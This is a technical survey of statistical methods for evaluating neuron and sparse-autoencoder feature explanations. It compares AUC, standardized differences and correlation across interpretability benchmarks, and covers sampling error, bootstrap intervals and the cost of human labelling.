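In the 2024 CoSy benchmark, Kopf and colleagues compared three methods on 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. MILAN came last on both scores for every network. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect were much closer to each other. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find the words that best fit the images that activate a neuron most.

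| Network (training data) | AUC, INVERT | AUC, CLIP-Dissect | Control-standardized difference, INVERT | Control-standardized difference, CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 4.62 | 4.98 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.89 | 0.78 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 2.70 | 4.59 |
| DenseNet161 (Places365) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 2.21 | 2.52 |
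| ResNet50 (Places365) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 3.54 | 3.73 |

The two scores rank different methods first on three networks: ResNet50 on ImageNet and both networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. On all three, INVERT has the best AUC and CLIP-Dissect has the best control-standardized difference.

Chance could easily explain all three reversals. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, the AUCs have standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.08 across neurons. With 50 neurons per method, the AUC gap of 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.014, and the gap of 0.36 on the other score has a standard error of about 0.48. These figures treat the two methods' scores as independent; comparing the methods neuron by neuron could be more precise. On the two Places365 networks, the gaps are also about one standard error or less. The methods differ by at least two standard errors on both scores only on ViT-B/16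 and DINO, where the two scores agree on which method is better.

Even if the reversals are real, they may be due more to the methods than to the explanations. INVERT optimizes AUC, so a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 on AUC is weak evidence that its labels are better.

Zaigrajew and colleagues reran the benchmark in 2026 to test LINE, their iterative method. They used 100 neurons per network and added a fourth method, Describe-and-Dissect, which captions crops of the most activating images and has a language model summarize the captions. They also reported the correlation between a neuron's activations and SigLIP's ratings of how well each real photograph matches the explanation. They added this score because neither CoSy score passes all the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues, in which correlation was the most consistent score.

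The averages for three of the six networks were:

| Network (training data) | Score | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | AUC | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| | Control-standardized difference | 5.28 | 3.56 | 2.81 | 3.40 |
| | Correlation | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| ResNet50 (Places365) | AUC | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| | Control-standardized difference | 4.27 | 3.69 | 2.04 | 2.74 |
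| | Correlation | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.057 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | AUC | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| | Control-standardized difference | 2.12 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| | Correlation | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.008 |

Comparing four methods in pairs on each of six networks gives 36 comparisons, two of which are ties on AUC. In the other 34, the control-standardized difference ranks the two methods in the opposite order from AUC twice, and the correlation does so 10 times.

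Both reversals between the CoSy scores occur on ResNet50 with ImageNet, where INVERT ranks second on AUC and last on the control-standardized difference. One reversal repeats the 2024 disagreement between INVERT and CLIP-Dissect. This time CLIP-Dissect's lead on the control-standardized difference is more than twice its standard error, while INVERT's lead on AUC is again only 0.01. The scores therefore disagree less than the opposite rankings suggest, because AUC barely separates the two methods.

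The correlation's ranking differs more seriously from those of the CoSy scores. On all six networks, both CoSy scores rank CLIP-Dissect above Describe-and-Dissect, and the correlation reverses the order. On three of them, the gap in correlation is more than four times its standard error. Zaigrajew and colleagues think that cropping leads Describe-and-Dissect to write overly broad descriptions, such as "various perched creatures", and that CoSy may favour more specific ones. This fits how the statistics work, since a correlation over all the images rewards broader coverage and the CoSy scores do not.

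The rankings may also differ because the CoSy scores use generated images of the concept, while the correlation uses real photographs rated by SigLIP. A broad phrase may be hard for the image generator to depict but easy for SigLIP to rate. To isolate the effect of the statistic, an evaluator would have to calculate all three scores from the same labelled photographs. The correlations are also very low, at most 0.081 on average, so even the method with the highest correlation explains little of the variation in activations.

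The list of candidate labels can matter more than the choice between the two CoSy scores. Kopf and colleagues added each dataset's class names to the explanation methods' vocabularies, but Zaigrajew and colleagues did not. On ResNet50 with Places365, INVERT's average AUC fell from 0.94 in the first benchmark to 0.84 in the second, and its control-standardized difference fell from 3.54 to 2.04. The neurons also differed, but the drop is probably mostly because INVERT had only ImageNet's object classes to describe a network trained on scenes.

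LINE's results show again that the statistic a method optimizes affects its ranking. Inside its loop, LINE scores each concept by the neuron's mean activation, which Zaigrajew and colleagues preferred to AUC because AUC often reaches its maximum. For a single neuron, this amounts to optimizing the control-standardized difference, one of the two scores that CoSy reports. LINE leads on both CoSy scores for all six networks, but on the correlation it comes second to Describe-and-Dissect for both Places365 networks.

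LINE also uses the same image generator as CoSy. When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE with a different generator, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods, and its correlation hardly changed.

The results for Contrastive Semantic Projection follow the same pattern, since the method that fits the whole range of activations led on correlation. *FADE* (2025) reports a related effect for language models. It used a simulated-activation score, which measures how well a model can predict a feature's activations from its description. Descriptions in the top tenth on this score were only marginally better than average on clarity (whether text written to fit the description activates the feature) and were worse on purity (whether other text leaves the feature inactive). The model that wrote them had trained on descriptions chosen for their simulated-activation scores.

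### How far the agreement goes

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) left the control-standardized difference out of its results because the statistic correlated so highly with AUC. The paper tested ways of finding a concept vector, which is a direction in a network's final layer that represents a concept such as "smiling". An image's score on the vector is a weighted sum of the layer's neurons, so the vector counts as a unit.

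That conclusion is reasonable for their setting, which avoids most of the conditions that make the two scores rank units differently. A weighted sum of many neurons is rarely exactly zero and often close to normally distributed, and they built the vectors from equal numbers of images with and without the concept. When both sets are normal with equal variances, the two scores must rank units identically. An SAE feature that is zero on 99 percent of inputs meets neither the normality nor the equal-variance condition.

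The wide range of quality among the methods also raises the correlation between scores. On CelebA, a collection of labelled photographs of faces, the methods' average AUCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.88 for one network. Almost any two sensible scores will correlate when some methods barely beat chance and others work well. Choosing between two good explanations is harder, and a high overall correlation is weak evidence that two scores would make the same choice.

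AUC cannot rank methods that all reach its maximum value. In one test, the concept was a type of image corruption, such as blur, and all but one of the methods had an average AUC of 1.00 on one of the networks. A standardized difference might still rank those methods.

For SAE features, the best evidence of agreement comes from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026). They started with the concept of reasoning and looked for features that represent it. They ran language models on 1,000 excerpts of step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 of ordinary web text, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded each feature's highest activation in every excerpt. They then kept the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d.

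To check whether the choice of score mattered, they repeated the selection on one layer of Gemma-3-4B, ranking features first by AUC and then by the ratio between the shares of reasoning and ordinary excerpts that activate each feature. They report substantial overlap among the three lists, and all three led to the same conclusion.

Some of that overlap comes from the filters. Under every ranking, a feature had to have a d of at least 0.3, an AUC of at least 0.6 and a very small p-value, so a feature with a high AUC but a d below 0.3 could never appear on the AUC list. The filters can also leave too few features for the ranking to affect which ones are selected. For Gemma-2-9B on one dataset, the results cover only 78 features instead of 100, presumably because no others passed, in which case all three rankings would have returned the same 78.

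The features on the AUC list have a mean d of 0.830 and a mean AUC of 0.667. If activations were normally distributed with equal variances, a d of 0.83 would imply an AUC of 0.72, and an AUC of 0.667 would correspond to a d of only 0.61. Averaging over features with different values of d could account for only a small part of the gap.

The whole gap between d and AUC could arise because features are silent on many excerpts. A feature that fires at a fixed strength on 42 percent of reasoning excerpts and 9 percent of the others, and is silent on the rest, has a d of 0.82 and an AUC of 0.67. Heavy-tailed activations could have a similar effect. A third possible cause is the paper's AUC formula, which, like the one in CoSy, gives no credit for ties. If Ma and colleagues programmed it as printed, and each feature was silent on a third of the excerpts in both sets, the missing credit would lower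 the AUC by about 0.06.

The list ranked by firing ratio has the same two means, 0.830 and 0.667. Either the two lists contain nearly the same features, or one table repeats figures from the other.

In this case the choice of statistic mattered much less than the choice of texts. Reasoning excerpts contain words such as "wait" and "let", so a feature that responds only to those words will rank high on any of the three statistics. Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the words that most activate each feature into ordinary text. In each of their main tests, between 45 and 90 percent of the candidate features responded at least weakly. On the layer where they compared rankings, the share was 90 percent for features ranked by d, 95 percent for those ranked by AUC and 96 percent for those ranked by the firing ratio.

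They then had a language model look for counterexamples to the features that had not responded. It wrote non-reasoning text that activated each feature, and paraphrased reasoning text so that the feature stopped responding. None of the 248 features tested in the main experiments met their definition of a reasoning feature. The definition is strict, since a feature must keep responding even when a model rewords the text to try to stop it. But the features failed because the comparison texts differed in vocabulary as well as in reasoning, and no effect size computed from those texts could have shown this.

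The two CoSy scores can also diverge in language models. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues introduced a method that writes five descriptions for each neuron. As a check, they replaced the descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL with descriptions of other neurons. The average AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.52, which is almost chance. The average control-standardized difference fell from 1.24 to 0.52, still well above the average of about zero for random labels in the original CoSy check.

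A few very large values probably raised that average, since the scores for the swapped descriptions had a standard deviation of 2.19. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues consider most drops in the control-standardized difference not significant because the standard deviations are so large. But a standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary, and the average of many scores varies less. The authors reported confidence intervals only for the average AUCs, so their results do not show which score detects the swap more reliably.

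### From activations to effects

A high score on a statistic computed from A1 and A0 cannot establish that amplifying or removing a feature is a good way to change a model's behaviour, because both lists depend only on the part of the network before the unit.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a stronger result. Even if a researcher observes the model's outputs as well as its activations, these observations generally do not determine what an intervention will do.

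In a small example from the paper, two units always have the same activation, and the output equals the activation of the second. Each unit predicts the output perfectly, so every correlation or rank test gives both the same score. But raising the first unit alone doesn't change the output, while raising the second by 1 raises the output by 1. Ordinary inputs cannot show this difference because they never change one unit without the other.

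The general proof uses the same idea. Activations on a set of prompts vary in some directions and stay constant in others. We can add a term to the output function that is zero on all the observed activations but slopes along one of the constant directions, and every observation stays the same. If the intervention moves the activations in that direction, its effect changes by an amount that depends on the slope. Because the slope could be anything, the data don't determine the size or sign of the effect.

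Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups of at most 11, so the observed activations in each group varied along at most 10 directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Almost all of a typical intervention lay outside those directions. A much larger and more varied set of prompts would cover more of the space.

With full access to a model, a researcher can calculate the missing information. One backward pass gives the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with each activation. Multiplying the gradient by the planned change in activation gives a prediction of the effect.

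Guo and colleagues compared this prediction with one from a linear probe, which fits a straight line to a feature's activation and the output across prompts. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer on tasks such as naming a country's capital. They then set single features to zero and checked how often each prediction had the right sign, among cases with some effect:

| Model | Gradient | Probe |
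|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe's figures look worse than guessing, but they count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last position in the text, so it predicts no effect for a feature that fires only at earlier positions. This problem affected about a third of the features tested on GPT-2 and the two Gemma models. It affected few on Llama, where the probe still did poorly, though the Llama results cover only 23 feature-task pairs. A probe that averages over positions avoided most of the problem but still overestimated the effects.

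The scores used to find features also did worse than the gradient. Guo and colleagues selected up to ten features per task with each score and removed them on new prompts. Removing the features selected by gradient changed the output more than removing those selected by correlation or rank test for every combination of model and task, and more than removing those selected by mean difference for most combinations.

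The gradient is also limited because it describes the effect of a small change. For most features, predictions based on it failed when the researchers raised the activation to five times its normal maximum. The experiments covered only one layer in each of four models.

*SWORDBENCH* also found that vectors that detect concepts equally well can differ in how much they affect the network's output. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed concept vectors from the final layer and measured how much accuracy the network lost on images without the concept. On CelebA, two methods had the same average AUC of 0.83, but removing one method's vectors lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while removing the other's lowered it by less than 1.

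They also tried to undo the effect of a watermark that makes a network misclassify photographs. In one test, the vectors from one method barely detected the watermark, but removing them restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Removing a much better detector restored less than two-thirds of it.

Ma and colleagues amplified the three features with the highest d for reasoning in one layer of Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy did not rise on either of two reasoning tests. On a set of difficult science questions, it fell from 38 percent to between 14 and 33 percent.

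These results do not count against an input-based explanation, because it doesn't describe the output. In the example with two units, "the second unit is active" would be a perfect explanation of the first, with an AUC of 1, even though the first unit has no effect on the output. Guo and colleagues also related a feature's activation to the model's answer, whereas an explanation's score relates the activation to whether the input matches the explanation's text. A high AUC for "text about beekeeping" is good evidence that such text activates the feature more than other text does. Predicting the effect of turning the feature off requires a gradient or an experiment that turns it off.

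## Sampling error and averaging over units

The standard error of an explanation's score is the standard deviation the score would have over many batches of inputs. The score plus or minus two standard errors is an approximate 95 percent confidence interval.

### How precise one score is

For normally distributed activations, Delacre and colleagues tabulate exact formulas. Once both sets have a few dozen inputs, these are close to

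SE of Cohen's d ≈ √[1/m + 1/n + d²/(2(m + n))]

SE of Δ ≈ √[s₁²/(m·s₀²) + 1/n + Δ²/(2n)]

where Δ is the control-standardized difference. The first formula assumes equal variances and the second does not.

For the AUC, Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give

SE of AUC = √{[AUC(1 − AUC) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − AUC²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − AUC²)] / mn}

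Q₁ is the probability that two random concept inputs both activate the unit more than a single random control does. Q₂ is the probability that one random concept input activates it more than either of two random controls does. An evaluator can estimate both from the data or use the approximations Q₁ = AUC/(2 − AUC) and Q₂ = 2·AUC²/(1 + AUC). The approximations assume exponential distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that normal and gamma distributions gave nearly the same standard errors.

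With 50 concept inputs, the standard errors are:

| Control inputs | Cohen's d of 1, equal spreads | Control-standardized difference of 2, concept spread five times the control spread | AUC of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.045 |
| 500 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.038 |
| 50,000 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.038 |

Increasing the number of controls from 500 to 50,000 barely changes the standard errors. A few hundred controls are enough to estimate the control distribution well, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 concept inputs. Generating 200 images instead of 50 would halve all three standard errors in the bottom row. The middle column is the most worrying, because its standard error gives a control-standardized difference of 2 a confidence interval from about 0.6 to 3.4.

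Fifty images is also a small sample for comparing two good explanations. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an evaluator needs 176 concept inputs and 176 controls per explanation to have an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90 in a one-sided test. With a practically unlimited control set, their formula still requires about 135 concept inputs per explanation.

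The running example is far smaller. For such small sets, the evaluator can calculate the standard error from the positions introduced with the AUC, which statisticians call placements. The square of the standard error is the variance of the concept inputs' positions among the controls, divided by m, plus the variance of the controls' positions among the concept inputs, divided by n. *Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic* notes that this method needs no special software. It also finds the method so closely linked to the jackknife, which recalculates the score with one input left out at a time, that users can choose either. The placement method gives 0.89 ± 0.10 for explanation A and 0.61 ± 0.17 for explanation B. The gap of 0.28 has a standard error of about 0.17, so five inputs per explanation are too few to establish that A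 fits better, even with the AUC, which separates the two most sensibly.

### When to use a bootstrap

A symmetric confidence interval works badly when the AUC is near its maximum of 1. An AUC of 0.98 from 50 images has a standard error of about 0.014, so an interval of two standard errors on either side extends past 1. Hanley and McNeil found in simulations that AUC estimates are skewed towards 0.5, and more so as the true AUC approaches 1.

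A bootstrap avoids the assumption of symmetry. The evaluator randomly draws m activations from the concept set and n from the control set, with replacement, and recalculates the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the scores is the confidence interval. This method is safer than the formulas when activations are skewed or often zero, and it works for statistics that have no standard formula. If several tokens come from the same passage, the evaluator should draw whole passages, since neighbouring tokens are not independent.

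A bootstrap shows how much explanation B's control-standardized difference depends on one input. About a third of the resamples leave out the activation of 20, and in those resamples the difference averages roughly 0.2 instead of 2.56.

But a bootstrap cannot supply values that the sample missed. If one matching image in a hundred activates a unit extremely strongly, a batch of 50 has a 60 percent chance of containing none, and then no resample will contain one either. This helps explain why, for some skewed data, the bootstrap intervals of Algina and colleagues missed the true standardized difference far too often. The bootstrap also fails when every matching input scores above every control. This is the case for explanation C, so every resample has an AUC of 1 and the interval has zero width. Yet with only five inputs, the data are consistent, at the usual 95 percent level, with up to 45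 percent of all matching inputs falling below the highest control.

### Twenty-four clips per description

A study of robot control shows how large the uncertainty can be. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) trained an SAE on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They looked for features whose strong activation is associated with success or failure at a task, and had a vision-language model describe what the robot was doing when each feature's activation rose. A second model, given only the description, then judged new video clips. An AUC measured how well its judgments matched the feature's activations.

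Rogers and colleagues estimate that a single AUC computed from 24 clips per description has an uncertainty of about ±0.2. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives the same figure for an AUC of 0.76 if half the clips are active. An individual score of 0.72 could therefore reflect a true AUC anywhere from near chance to excellent.

The average over 12 combinations of feature and task was 0.76, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.87. Giving the judge descriptions of other features, as a comparison, lowered the average to 0.58. The mean advantage of the right description was 0.17, and its confidence interval depends on what is resampled. Resampling only the clips gave an interval from 0.10 to 0.24, while resampling the feature-task combinations as well widened it to −0.01 to 0.35.

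The narrower interval applies to these 12 descriptions on other clips. The wider one applies to descriptions of other features, so it is more relevant to a reader judging the method. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because the 12 combinations involve only eight different features. Rogers and colleagues conclude that the results support the method as a whole but that each description remains a hypothesis.

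### The best of many labels

Methods such as INVERT score many candidate labels and keep the one with the highest score, which inflates that score. Suppose 1,000 labels all have a true AUC of 0.80 for a unit, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 0.038. The highest measured score will be about 0.92 on average, although that label is no better than the rest. Real candidates differ in quality and their errors are correlated, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it is hard to avoid when several labels are nearly tied.

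*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares the problem to a famous demonstration in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found places in its brain that appeared to respond. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper repeats the exercise on a language model with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activation patterns had a statistically significant correlation with whether the review was positive.

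A correction for multiple tests would remove these weak correlations, but a label that passes a strict test can still have an inflated effect size. Choosing the label on one set of inputs and scoring it on another fixes this. With generated images, that only requires generating a new batch. Using separate inputs matters most for methods like LINE, which uses five images per concept during its search, so the scores that guide its choices are much noisier than CoSy's.

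*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also warns that an effect can be clearly above chance but no larger than in a randomized network. Testing on fresh inputs cannot reveal this problem, but an evaluator who suspects it can run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the scores.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a limit on how wrong the search can go. With K candidate labels, N labelled inputs and base rate p, every measured AUC lies within

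r = √[ln(2K/δ) / (2p(1 − p)N)]

of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. The chosen label's true score is then at most 2r below that of the best candidate.

For 1,000 labels and 50,000 images, with δ at 5 percent, r is 0.03 if each label matches a tenth of the images and 0.33 if each matches one in a thousand. An r of 0.33 makes the guarantee almost worthless, since it allows a loss of 0.65. For labels that rare, going from a thousand labels to a million raises r only from 0.33 to 0.42. Having rare labels therefore increases r more than having many labels, at least in this worst-case bound.

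In simulations with a concept that matched one input in a thousand, Yan and colleagues found that AUC and recall stabilized much more slowly than precision and IoU. AUC and recall both depend on the few matching inputs. Accuracy stabilized fastest, but that is a poor reason to use it. A score can be stable simply because it hardly responds to anything, and accuracy was one of the worst scores at detecting missing labels in NeuronEval.

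Yan and colleagues also suggest reporting several labels when the data do not clearly favor one. They resample the images 100 times, repeat the search each time, and keep the most frequent top labels until these cover at least 95 of the 100 runs. On ResNet-50 neurons, the labels chosen by Network Dissection varied less across resamples than those chosen by CLIP-Dissect, which included abstract words such as "fostering".

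They derive a probability that the collected labels include the right one, provided it is among the candidates and beats the others by a fixed margin. The proof treats the 100 runs as independent experiments, but they all reuse one dataset and share its chance features. The procedure is therefore more convincing as a measure of stability than as a guarantee that the right label was collected.

### Averaging over units

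A benchmark that averages scores over units is a small meta-analysis, with units in place of studies. In this invented example, two explanation methods, X and Y, each describe the same five units:

| Unit | Control-standardized difference, X | Control-standardized difference, Y | AUC, X | AUC, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
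| 4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 2.3 | 4.3 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Median | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

X is better on four of the five units, but Y has nearly twice the mean control-standardized difference because of its score of 15 on unit 5. Y could get such a high score by finding an excellent explanation, or because the unit barely varies on the controls. On the AUC, Y gains only 0.02 on that unit, and X has the higher mean.

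The median does not depend on how extreme the 15 is, and it favours X on both scores. It can also hide failures, because two methods may have almost the same median even if one fails completely on 5 percent of units and the other on 40 percent. For standardized differences, an evaluator can report both the median and the share of units that score no better than a random explanation.

### Weights and differences between units

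Meta-analysts often weight each study by 1/SE², so that precise results count for more. Weighting units' AUCs this way favors high scores, because the standard error shrinks as the AUC approaches 1. With 50 concept inputs and a very large control set, the standard error is 0.038 at an AUC of 0.80 and 0.014 at 0.98. A unit at 0.98 would therefore get about seven times the weight of a unit at 0.80, and their weighted average would be 0.96, compared with an unweighted average of 0.89. A unit with a measured AUC of 1 could get infinite weight, because its estimated standard error could be zero.

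Precision weights limit the influence of unit 5. If the inputs matching Y's explanation vary ten times as much as the controls in unit 5, and the two groups have equal spreads in the other units, Y's weighted average falls from 4.3 to 1.7. But the weights depend on the explanation, so X's average could give unit 5 full weight while Y's almost leaves it out. The comparison between the two methods would then use a different mixture of units for each.

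The weights 1/SE² suit studies that all estimate the same effect, but some units are much easier to describe than others. Meta-analysts call such real differences heterogeneity and add their variance to each SE² before calculating the weights. When heterogeneity is large, the weights become nearly equal. An equally weighted mean is also simple to interpret, because it estimates how well a method explains a randomly chosen unit on average.

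The share of the variance that reflects real differences between units, rather than sampling error, varies between studies. In the robotics study, the 12 AUCs have a variance of about 0.034, and a standard error of 0.10 in each would account for about 0.010 of it, or 30 percent. In CoSy's check with random labels, the AUCs had a standard deviation of about 0.21 across neurons, and each AUC had a standard error of about 0.04 with 50 images, so sampling error accounts for only about 4 percent of the variance. Generating more images per neuron would therefore hardly make CoSy's average more precise, but testing four times as many neurons would halve its standard error.

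Benchmark tables often print a number after "±" without explaining it. It may be the standard deviation across units, which does not shrink as the benchmark grows, or the standard error of the mean, which is that standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of units. With 50 units, the standard error is about a seventh of the standard deviation, so a reader who mistakes one for the other can misjudge whether two methods differ.

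### Comparing methods on the same units

In the five-unit example, X's mean AUC is 0.042 higher than Y's. If the two columns are treated as unrelated samples, this difference has a standard error of 0.032. Subtracting Y's score from X's for each unit gives 0.06, 0.04, 0.06, 0.07 and −0.02, and the mean of these differences has a standard error of 0.016. The standard error is smaller because units 1 and 3 are hard for both methods and unit 2 is easier for both, and subtraction removes that shared variation. Hanley and McNeil make the same point about two medical tests on the same patients, where a paired analysis needs far fewer cases.

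Pairing does not fix the standardized differences. Y's mean lead of 2.0 has a paired standard error of 2.5, because pairing does not remove the difference of 12 on unit 5. The standard error does at least show that the lead is not evidence for Y.

### Estimating a correlation with fewer human labels

The correlation needs a label for every input in the dataset, which is expensive when people provide the labels. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that labelling 50,000 images for a single explanation costs about $600. A small random sample cannot replace the full set, because a sample of 180 images has an 84 percent chance of containing no examples of a concept that appears in 0.1 percent of images.

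The first remedy is importance sampling. SigLIP estimates how well each image matches the explanation, and the evaluator then mostly shows people the images that should contribute most to the correlation, such as those that activate the neuron strongly and probably match. A fifth of the sampling probability is spread evenly over all images, so any image can be selected. To correct for the uneven sampling, the evaluator weights each image by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability. Importance sampling reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

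The second remedy addresses mistakes by the raters, who gave the wrong answer about 23 percent of the time. For a rare concept, false matches can outnumber true ones. *Beyond Top Activations* therefore uses Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability that the image matches. With a prior of 5 percent, two "yes" votes out of three raise the probability to only 15 percent, and three out of three raise it to 66 percent. A majority vote would treat the image as a certain match in both cases. The Bayesian method cuts the number of ratings per image to about a third.

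Together the two methods reduce the cost of evaluating 1,000 explanations about fortyfold, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. The $2,160 paid for three ratings on each of 180 images per explanation. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), reported larger savings, by factors of about 30 and 5 for the two methods. It estimated the raters' error rate at 13 percent from five neurons with unambiguous concepts, while the final version used ten neurons.

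The study compared five explanation methods on 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation, though even the best averages were only about 0.2. On the vision transformer, it scored 0.245 to CLIP-Dissect's 0.157 when SigLIP supplied the prior, but only 0.102 to 0.093 when every image had the same prior. Linear Explanations learns from SigLIP's labels, so a SigLIP prior may favour it. The significance tests treated the methods' scores as independent samples, although all five methods described the same neurons. A paired test might have settled some of the closer comparisons.
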